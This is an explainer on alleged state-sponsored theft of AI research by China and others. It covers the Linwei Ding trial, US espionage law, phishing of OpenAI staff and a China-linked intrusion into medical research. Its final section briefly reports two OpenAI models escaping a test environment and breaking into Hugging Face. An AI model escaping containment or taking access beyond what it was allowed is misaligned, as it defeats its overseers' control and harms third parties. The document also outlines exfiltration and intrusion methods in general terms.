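# State-sponsored theft of AI research and intellectual property by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia

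## What is there to steal in AI, and when is a theft a state's?

In state-sponsored theft of AI technology, a government or people working for its benefit take AI research, software, hardware designs or model capabilities from foreign companies and universities. It is a form of economic espionage, which the US Congress made a federal crime in 1996. AI has become a target because a small number of companies, most of them American, spend enormous sums on models whose essential parts fit on a few disks, and sometimes in an engineer's memory. Four states are usually accused: China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Most of the public record concerns China, and very little concerns Iran or Russia. Proving that a theft happened is usually easier than proving that a government was behind it.

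### What a thief can take

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on text, images and code. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards. The US research organisation RAND (2024) judged weights the asset most worth guarding, because they are the product of all the costly computing, data and unpublished refinements that went into the model. It cited training costs, now dated, of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief may be able to work out from the file itself. The defender's one advantage is that the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than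 a copied document.

A stolen training method or unpublished finding improves every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that is ready to use. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also from RAND, that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. Their example of a valuable method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer a model's behaviour. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have made each of its later models more usable.

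A training recipe is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to follow it. By that reasoning, unpublished methods are worth far more to China, which has large AI companies, than to a country that could only resell them. Methods are also hard to keep secret. Specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

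Source code records many of these methods in working form and saves a thief months of engineering. According to RAND, training data matter less because developers often collect them from public sources or buy them, though a company may also hold data that nobody else has. Designs for chips and data centres can show a rival how to build or connect processors for training models, but the rival still needs factories able to make the parts. The case against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding centres on more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about Google's AI infrastructure, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

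That leaves a model's outputs, the answers it gives to paying customers, which a rival company can get without breaking in. If the rival trains its own model on enough of these answers, a technique called distillation, it can reproduce some of the original model's abilities without having its weights.

### How the material gets out

In a network intrusion, attackers exploit a software flaw or trick an employee, then move through the company's systems to the files they want. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a study for the US think tank ITIF, describes a break-in at Google that began when an employee clicked a link in a message in 2009. The attackers stole part of the company's source code in what was later called Operation Aurora.

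Insiders already have the access that hackers must gain. Some take their employer's files to a new job, some stay and pass material out for years, and others let outsiders in. Recruiters no longer need to meet insiders in person. The law firm Steptoe relays an FBI warning about online consultancies, fronted by AI-generated personas, that first commission a harmless research paper and later ask for proprietary information.

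A false hire is someone who gets a job under an invented or stolen identity. The FBI warned that when the job is remote, accomplices in the United States supply the computer or network connection that hides the worker's location. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in its 2026 stock-market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (reported in Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

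Research collaborations lawfully give foreign scientists access to unpublished work through joint projects and visiting posts. Partners intend to share most of what they exchange, and theft begins when one takes what the other had withheld. Investing through a stake, a joint venture or a local subsidiary can similarly provide access to documents or a base for hiring people with valuable knowledge. Tromblay describes Chinese subsidiaries and consulting firms in the United States that recruit American employees for their knowledge.

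The last route is the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese firms barred from buying access directly send their requests through a grey market of intermediaries, called transfer stations, which disguise where the traffic comes from.

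The most important route for theft depends on the asset. For training methods, the roughly twenty experts at Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop consistently ranked human sources first, ahead of technical attacks. This ranking is based on their judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it makes sense because people can pass on a training method in conversation, which they can't do with model weights.

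### Four degrees of state involvement

A government may direct a theft by instructing an officer or a contractor. The contractor can appear to have no link to the state. In 2025, Italy arrested an employee of a Shanghai company at the request of the United States. According to Tromblay, the employee had taken hacking instructions from the Shanghai bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

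A government may instead pay or reward people who bring technology home, without choosing the target or the method. China's Thousand Talents Program, launched in 2008 to attract scientists and their research, is the best-known case, and Tromblay counts economic espionage as a significant part of it. The programme is proof of an incentive, but taking part in it is not in itself theft.

Toleration is a still weaker form of state involvement, in which officials know what a company is doing and let it continue. The NSA, CISA and FBI described this when they wrote that six Chinese AI companies had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not write that Beijing had ordered it. The weakest connection is that a theft merely benefits the state, because a stronger domestic industry strengthens the country. Almost any theft by a Chinese, Russian or Iranian firm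 would meet that description, so meeting it is little evidence of government involvement.

Chinese law makes these distinctions harder to draw. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist with intelligence work, and companies with more than three Communist Party members must set up a party cell. Tromblay concludes that Chinese agencies, firms and universities form a single espionage ecosystem. This is a reasonable account of risk, but it is not evidence that the state was involved in a particular theft, because the legal power to demand help exists whether or not officials used it.

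In diplomacy, a state's degree of involvement in a theft determines what other governments can accuse it of. In 2015 Barack Obama announced an agreement with Xi Jinping that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. A government that directs such theft plainly breaks that promise, and one that rewards it may do so too. A government that only looked away can argue that it kept its word. The wording arguably doesn't cover an engineer who walks out with a hard drive, because that theft involves no hacking.

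### The two American crimes

U.S. courts distinguish state theft from other theft through two offences, sections 1831 and 1832 of title 18, which appear together in the *Economic espionage* pages of the U.S. Code.

| | Section 1831, economic espionage | Section 1832, trade-secret theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | The defendant intends an economic benefit for anyone other than the owner |
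| Harm to the owner | Not an element | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will injure an owner |
| Link to commerce | Not an element | The secret relates to a product or service in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce |
| Acts covered | Stealing or obtaining by fraud; unauthorised copying or sending; knowingly receiving stolen secrets; attempt; conspiracy | The same |
| Maximum for a person | 15 years in prison, a $5 million fine, or both | 10 years in prison, a fine under the general federal rules, or both |
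| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

Both offences require a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. Published papers and the weights of open-weight models, which anyone may download, therefore cannot qualify. The same definitions exclude reverse engineering and independent discovery from "improper means" of acquiring a secret.

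The word "benefit" in section 1831 is broad. *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, interprets it to include reputational, strategic or tactical gains as well as money. The difficulty arises when the recipient is a company, because prosecutors must then show that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. A majority government stake is not enough to meet this test, and a stake of only 10 per cent does not rule it out, because what matters is whether the government directs the company's activities in practice. If a foreign company steals for itself and there is no evidence of state sponsorship, section 1831 does not apply and prosecutors have to use section 1832 instead. Thefts that a state merely tolerates or benefits from therefore tend to be treated as ordinary trade-secret theft.

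Jurors can convict under section 1831 without finding that a foreign state requested the theft, because the central element is the defendant's state of mind. *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, requires jurors to decide whether the defendant intended or knew that a foreign state, instrumentality or agent would benefit. However, the attached comment reserves the charge for cases with evidence of state-sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity, so the trial record should contain some such evidence. For attempt and conspiracy, prosecutors need not prove that the material was a trade secret, only that the defendant reasonably believed it was.

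Another limit is that both sections apply to acts abroad only if the offender is American or an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors can often add charges of computer fraud, wire fraud or acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

### Attribution and the ladder of evidence

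Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an operation and for whom. With hackers, analysts start from traces such as the servers an intruder used, malicious code that turns up in several break-ins, working hours and the choice of victims. Overlaps let them group incidents under one name. Tying the group to a government agency takes further evidence, such as a careless login, a company registration or an intercepted message, and intruders can plant false clues. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks even harder to detect and punish. With insiders, the employer's logs may quickly identify the account that copied the files, but establishing a link to a government depends on private messages, business plans or an application to a talent programme.

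Claims of state theft reach the public through seven kinds of source. The list below ranks them by how rigorously someone other than the accuser has tested the claim, not by how likely it is to be true, since an intelligence agency may know more than any jury will hear. Different parts of one case can also rank differently. For example, a court record may support the claim of copying while only a newspaper's sources support the claim that a state was involved.

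1. A conviction means that jurors found every element proved beyond reasonable doubt after the defence had attacked the evidence, or that the defendant pleaded guilty. It establishes what one person did and intended. It does not establish that a government gave the order or used the material. Judges can also overturn a jury's verdict, and the one against Ding in January 2026 was not the last word in his case.

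2. An indictment requires only that a grand jury, which hears the prosecution alone, find probable cause. It is often the most detailed account available, with dates and file names, but if the accused stay in a country that will not extradite them nobody ever tests it. The choice of charge is informative too. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting communications, and IANS notes that prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any government.

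3. A sanction is a decision by the executive, without a trial and sometimes on classified evidence. It shows that a government was prepared to name someone and accept the diplomatic cost. Steptoe dates the first sanctions under PAIPA, the 2022 US law against significant trade-secret theft by foreign persons, to early 2026.

4. A government advisory gives the judgement of agencies that can see intercepted communications and reports from many victims. Outsiders generally cannot check the intelligence behind it, so the exact words matter. If the NSA, CISA and FBI used "likely" as US intelligence standards define it, they put the chance of Chinese government awareness at roughly 55 to 80 per cent. That is well short of a criminal court's standard, and awareness is well short of direction.

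5. A company statement is good evidence of what happened on the company's own systems and much weaker evidence of who was behind it. Anthropic's filing establishes that the company believes false applicants have targeted it; the quoted sentence does not identify who sent them. The commercial interest pulls both ways. AI companies gain when governments restrict Chinese competitors or put a rival's progress down to copying, and they lose customers when they admit to a breach. Investors can sue over false statements in a filing, which encourages accuracy, but also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of.

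6. A security firm's report can connect break-ins at many victims, which no single victim can do. The firm also sells protection against the threat it describes. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* promotes RAND's 2024 study, which the security firm's own chief executive co-wrote. That does not make the study wrong, but it is a reason to look for confirmation from someone with nothing to sell. Firms are limited by what they can observe, too. FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might simply have become stealthier.

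7. A press report can bring out what companies and governments would rather keep quiet, and it is only as good as sources whom readers often cannot identify. In December 2026 the New York Times drew on court records and more than 20 interviews to describe growing espionage against AI companies. One Google engineer, speaking anonymously, told the paper that he had reported a woman who approached him at a gym, and that he later heard she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the paper. IANS's summary of the story does not name a country she might have worked for.

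## What do the trade-secret trials with ties to China show?

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit the Chinese government. An FBI official, quoted in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Seven months later the trial judge acquitted Ding on every espionage count but upheld his convictions for trade-secret theft. The public record of the case shows in detail how an insider took AI technology out of a company, but contains very little about the Chinese state.

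### What Ding took from Google

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Google trains large AI models in data centres where thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Some of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company, and others are tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs itself for neural network calculations. Ding's job was to develop software that helped the GPUs run efficiently, and it gave him access to confidential files on the data centres' hardware and software.

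The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three covered the TPU chip's internal specifications, the design of the machines and systems that contain it, and the software that divides work among connected TPUs. Two covered the custom machines that Google builds around its GPUs and the software that lets those GPUs communicate. The remaining two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over communication tasks from a server's main processor, and its software. The material also described how Google's software turns thousands of chips into a single supercomputer.

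The documents in the seven categories were useful for building the computer system on which a company trains its models, but they did not include model weights or the recipe for training a particular model. Government experts testified that the documents would let someone "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that Google had spent more than ten years developing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Google hoped that some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

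### How he copied the files

Ding copied text from Google's internal documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain data transfers, but prosecutors said Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection. A likely reason is that each PDF was a new file with no obvious connection to the original document. The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. In December 2023, shortly before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

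Published figures for the theft differ, partly because they count different things. Early accounts of the charges put it at more than 500 files, and the 2025 indictment at more than 1,000. By the trial, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. They asked the jury to treat only 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000 pages probably refers to this smaller set.

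Google noticed Ding on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account from China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as a Chinese company's chief executive at an investor conference. Its investigators searched his network history only after that, and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. They also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

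### The two Chinese companies

Ding's first known business contact was Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to make software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. About three weeks after his first upload, its chief executive began sending him emails, which indicated that the company had offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023, and from December he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. On 17 April 2023 the chief executive told potential investors that Ding was Rongshu's chief technology officer.

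By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to sell a cluster management system, the program that assigns work to the chips in a supercomputer. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, accepted the company and agreed to invest for a 7 per cent stake. In November Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A few days later he sent colleagues a document that mentioned the company's experience with Google's platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

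Prosecutors' evidence of a connection to the Chinese government dated from later in 2023. On 17 November Ding circulated a presentation that cited national policies promoting AI and computing infrastructure. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". An internal memo of 14 December described plans to sell Zhisuan's services to government agencies and universities. At trial prosecutors added that Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom machine-learning chips.

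These dates created a problem for the prosecution. The indictment placed the crime in every count between June 2022 and April 2023, but all the documents it cited as evidence of intent to benefit Beijing dated from November or December 2023.

### The trial

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025, prosecutors raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, with one of each for every category of secrets. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated what he did.

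In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the section 1831 charge against Ding. He held that the section requires neither government sponsorship nor the actual disclosure of a secret, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He found the plan to provide services directly to government bodies enough for the charge to go forward. He was much more doubtful about the argument that Ding meant to advance Beijing's AI policy, and he warned prosecutors that they had to prove a benefit to China's government, not just to the country. Without that distinction, section 1831 would cover almost any theft by a Chinese AI start-up, and prosecutors could treat an engineer who stole only to get rich as a spy for China.

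At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made some of the information public. Prosecutors had alleged in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work required them. The jury sided with the prosecution, but if the defence's figure is correct, a very large number of people were in a position to steal valuable designs from Google.

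The defence also argued that Ding had done nothing with the files. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors replied that Ding had uploaded more Google documents when potential investors in China asked for more technical detail. The jurors deliberated for three hours and found him guilty on all 14 counts.

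Ding's nationality was an issue before and after the trial. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. After the verdict, Ding sought a new trial, arguing that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The judge rejected that claim in June 2026.

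### Why the judge upheld theft but not espionage

Both crimes depend on what the defendant intended when he took the secrets. For trade-secret theft, it was enough that Ding intended to benefit himself or his company economically, and Chhabria found the evidence of that intent "overwhelming". According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria concluded that Ding had uploaded the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company Ding was then setting up with a partner in China.

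For economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that by April 2023 Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August 2026 Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could have found this beyond a reasonable doubt. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that between September and December 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element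 of the crime.

The prosecution's best argument was that a plan can exist long before anyone writes it down. At a hearing in June 2026, the prosecutor Casey Boome said a reasonable jury could find that in May 2022 Ding already planned to work with Chinese state entities. Jurors often have to infer a defendant's intent from his later actions, and a judge reviewing a guilty verdict must read the evidence in the prosecution's favour. Chhabria himself accepted that Ding had a commercial purpose when he uploaded the files, although Zhisuan was still taking shape.

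However, evidence from the time of the uploads, including Ding's job offer and his meetings with investors, supports a commercial purpose. Nothing comparable tied him to the government in that period. In May 2022 he had not yet received the emails from Rongshu, and a year later he was running a different company with a different product. His search for state customers in autumn 2023 is therefore weak evidence of his intent when he began copying, and the judge's reading is more convincing.

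Prosecutors also argued that the uploads were part of a continuing crime that included the download to Ding's computer in December 2023, by which time he was seeking state customers. Chhabria answered that the theft was already complete in April and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to find a second theft in December. Fondo said that prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences" at the trial. The acquittal was therefore partly due to how they presented the case, and a charge centred on December might have had a better chance. Prosecutors would still have faced the judge's finding that Ding did not intend to give secrets to anyone in government.

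Section 1831 did not require prosecutors to prove that Ding was working for China, only that he had the required intent, and they failed to prove that. Some accounts of the ruling overstate the requirement, including The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, which attributes the result to a failure to prove that he was working for China. Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* records that a federal appeals court had already taken the same view of the section as Chhabria, in the case of an engineer who sought partners and funding from Chinese government bodies.

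The theft also looked amateurish. Chhabria called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. Ding's clumsiness doesn't support the FBI's statement after the verdict that he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", though it doesn't rule out state involvement, since governments can recruit amateurs. The trial record fits an entrepreneur who hoped the state would become a customer and perhaps a sponsor.

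### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years on each of the seven theft counts. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026).

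By October Ding was appealing his conviction and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department could also appeal the acquittal. American law normally bars prosecutors from appealing when a jury acquits, but here an appeals court could restore the jury's guilty verdict without a second trial. In August the department had not said whether it would appeal, and it is unclear whether it has done so since.

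### What talent programmes and the National Intelligence Law prove

Chinese talent programmes offer salaries, research money, laboratory space and other rewards to people with valuable expertise. National, provincial and city authorities run them, and the one Ding applied to was based in Shanghai. In the indictment, prosecutors described such programmes as a way to get people working abroad to send their knowledge and research to China. After the verdict, the Justice Department described them more mildly, as encouraging people to come to China and contribute to its economic and technological growth. Both descriptions can be true, because the same programme may recruit one scientist who brings only experience and another who brings a former employer's files.

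An application can still be useful evidence about an individual, because it records what the applicant offered, when he offered it, and what he thought the government wanted. If an engineer applied first, promised a specific technology and then copied his employer's documents about it, a jury could reasonably connect the application to the copying. Ding prepared his application about seven months after the last upload in the main series. In it he made a broad promise to improve China's computing power, which is not an offer of Google's secrets. The application shows that by then he wanted government support, and it may show that he was willing to exploit what he had taken, but it does not show that an official had asked him to take anything.

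The duty to assist intelligence work, in Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, is even less informative about an individual because it binds citizens as well as organisations. They must keep secret what they learn about the work, and the article promises state protection to those who help. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask organisations and citizens for the help they need.

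These provisions give companies good reason to worry about confidential files that reach China. Once a start-up there holds another company's chip designs, an intelligence agency can demand its cooperation, and the start-up would find it hard to refuse or to tell anyone. But Article 7 applies to more than a billion people, including the thief's honest colleagues, so prosecutors still need evidence of a request, a payment, a contact or an intention. Because the duty of secrecy makes such evidence harder to find, its absence does not prove that no request was made.

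### The cases against Apple engineers, Ji Wang and Huawei

Before Ding, prosecutors had charged three former Apple engineers with stealing secrets from the company's self-driving-car project. Xiaolang Zhang told Apple that he planned to join the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. The FBI arrested him in 2018, and he later pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) record that the judge reduced his sentencing level at the government's request, under a guideline that rewards substantial assistance to prosecutors. Jizhong Chen, charged in 2019, had applied for a job at a Chinese self-driving company. Prosecutors announced charges against Weibao Wang in 2023, five years after he left for China.

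Self-driving cars depend on AI to interpret sensor data and decide how to move. Weibao Wang's case has the clearest connection to AI because prosecutors accuse him of taking source code for Apple's autonomous system, while Zhang's case centred on hardware. In all three cases prosecutors charged trade-secret theft and did not have to show any benefit to the Chinese government. The engineers took, or allegedly took, valuable technology on their way to Chinese competitors, but the cases are not evidence that Beijing directed them.

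A court did find an intended benefit to the Chinese state in the case of Ji Wang, a former scientist at the American glass and fibre manufacturer Corning, who was found guilty of economic espionage in 2025. His case concerned optical fibre for high-powered lasers, not AI, but it confirms that prosecutors can win under section 1831 when their evidence links the theft to the government itself. They lost such a case against Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese manufacturer of memory chips, which a US court cleared in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. That dispute was about the general memory market, although AI computers also need memory chips.

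Huawei is a much larger company, but its conviction in November 2026 adds little to the evidence on AI. In a 2020 indictment, prosecutors accused the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer of racketeering and of conspiring to steal trade secrets from American companies. The technology included source code for internet routers, antenna designs and a robot for testing phones. Huawei now also makes AI chips, but the charges did not cover them. The indictment did not charge economic espionage, so the conviction did not require proof that Huawei meant to benefit the Chinese government.

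| Defendant | Technology | Connection to AI | Was a benefit to the Chinese state proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI supercomputers | Direct | No; the judge overturned the jury's finding |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Jizhong Chen and Weibao Wang | Apple's self-driving-car project | Direct for Weibao Wang's source code, less so for hardware | No; prosecutors charged only trade-secret theft |
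| Ji Wang | Optical fibre for lasers | None | Yes |
| Fujian Jinhua | Memory chips | Indirect | No; the court cleared the company |
| Huawei | Routers, antennas and phone testing | None | No; the indictment had no espionage count |

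## What have Chinese state hackers taken from AI companies and researchers?

Hackers in China almost never stand trial in the United States, so the evidence about their attacks on AI comes mainly from security firms and the companies attacked. It includes a failed attempt to hack OpenAI's staff and a long intrusion into medical research institutions, where hackers copied emails on many subjects, including AI. It does not show Chinese state hackers taking a model's weights, source code or training methods from an AI developer. In 2026 a criminal gang claimed to have taken more from one AI company than investigators have publicly traced to any Chinese group.

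### The phishing emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 a few AI specialists received emails from someone posing as a ChatGPT user who needed technical help. The attachment, "some problems.zip", contained a file that would display a list of error messages while secretly installing SugarGh0st, a program that lets an intruder control a computer, record what its owner types and copy files.

The security firm Proofpoint described the emails in its *Security Brief*. Fewer than ten people appeared to be targets, all with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which the firm did not name. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that some of its employees had received such emails. The month, malware and attachment name match, and Proofpoint supplied the picture of the email in OpenAI's account, so the two accounts almost certainly describe the same attack.

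OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes. The hackers also wrote to personal addresses, which an employer's filters do not normally protect, but OpenAI said the attempts failed and reported no infected computers. No theft resulting from the emails has been disclosed.

The link to China is plausible but thin. In 2023, Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, noticed traces of the Chinese language in earlier SugarGh0st attacks. Proofpoint found the same traces in earlier attacks by the group but had no other intelligence to strengthen the attribution. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an older trojan that many Chinese-speaking hackers use. Cisco Talos later cited the emails to AI experts as a sign of the program's "wider adoption" against different industries. If more groups are using it, its presence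 is weaker evidence of who sent it. OpenAI relied on an unnamed "credible source" and called the group a "suspected China-based adversary". Neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI claimed to know that the Chinese government had ordered the attack.

Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably after unpublished information about generative AI. Their choice of recipients and their interest in reaching "technical personnel" support that. Proofpoint also noted that on 8 May Reuters had reported American plans to restrict China's access to AI. This is a weaker argument, because Proofpoint first observed the malicious files that same day, so the hackers had almost no time to react to the news.

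### Two years inside medical research

The most substantial case began in September 2023, when hackers broke into a server at a North American medical research institution, where they stayed active until November 2025. Google's threat intelligence group calls the hackers UNC6508, a label for a cluster of activity it has not yet matched to a named group. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes the intrusion step by step.

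The server ran REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build databases and surveys. Google could not establish how the hackers first got in, though it saw them probing other institutions for old versions of REDCap still running. Three months after the break-in, they installed malware that recorded users' passwords and copied itself into each new version when the institution upgraded REDCap. More than a year later, one of the stolen passwords also opened an administrator's account on the institution's wider network.

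The hackers used that account to create an email rule of the kind administrators use to enforce policies on what staff may send. The rule, its name misspelled as "Patroit", searched messages for certain keywords and addresses and forwarded every match to a Gmail account. The hackers needed no further malware for this, and nobody whose messages matched would have seen anything unusual.

The hackers therefore took emails. Their search terms covered military strategy, foreign policy, advanced technology and medicine, and Google listed AI among their interests, alongside uncrewed vehicles and offensive cyber programmes. One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that had broken out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. The hackers wrote the search terms for their own use, so the terms are unusually good evidence of what they hoped to find, but not of what they took. Google did not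 identify any AI research among the forwarded messages, and the known victims were hospitals, universities, military health institutions and medical regulators, none of them an AI developer.

Google had "high confidence" that one group, UNC6508, carried out the attacks, because they shared infrastructure, malware and types of target. It did not use that phrase for the group's connection to Beijing, which is probable. Google based that connection on the match between the hackers' interests and those of the Chinese state, and noted that they hid behind hijacked routers and home internet connections, as Chinese groups now often do.

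Google found the same malware at several organisations in the United States and Canada, and Whitsell told CyberScoop, "We don't know the full extent or impact of the campaign." By September 2026, Google was placing more emphasis on AI. Its new report described UNC6508 as a group that specifically targets proprietary AI research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Google may have learned more over the summer, but the article includes no example of AI research that the group had stolen.

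### AI companies breached by someone else

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later in an article that The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Nobody has attributed the breach to a state, but it is the clearest case here of someone stealing unpublished design information from a leading AI developer.

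OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They did not inform the FBI, so it had no chance to check this at the time. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, warned its board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. The memo is not evidence that China was involved in the breach. OpenAI later dismissed him, for reasons the two sides dispute. OpenAI told reporters that it had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue", according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*.

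In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP spread malicious code through TanStack, ready-made software that developers build into their own programs. Notebookcheck reported that the victims included OpenAI, the code-hosting company GitHub and the French AI developer Mistral, and that the attackers mainly sought passwords and internal source code. TeamPCP then offered 450 of Mistral's code repositories for sale at about $25,000. The files reportedly included code for training, fine-tuning and testing models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*.

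Mistral (2026) gave a narrower account, in which the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect the company's main infrastructure. Both accounts could be true, since a developer's laptop can hold a lot of code or the passwords to reach it. However, the description of the stolen data comes largely from people who were trying to sell it. If that description was accurate, any government could have bought an AI company's training code for less than the price of a new car, without hacking anyone, though there is no public evidence that one did.

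A skilled intruder does not always work for a state. According to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models.

### What CrowdStrike's percentages measure

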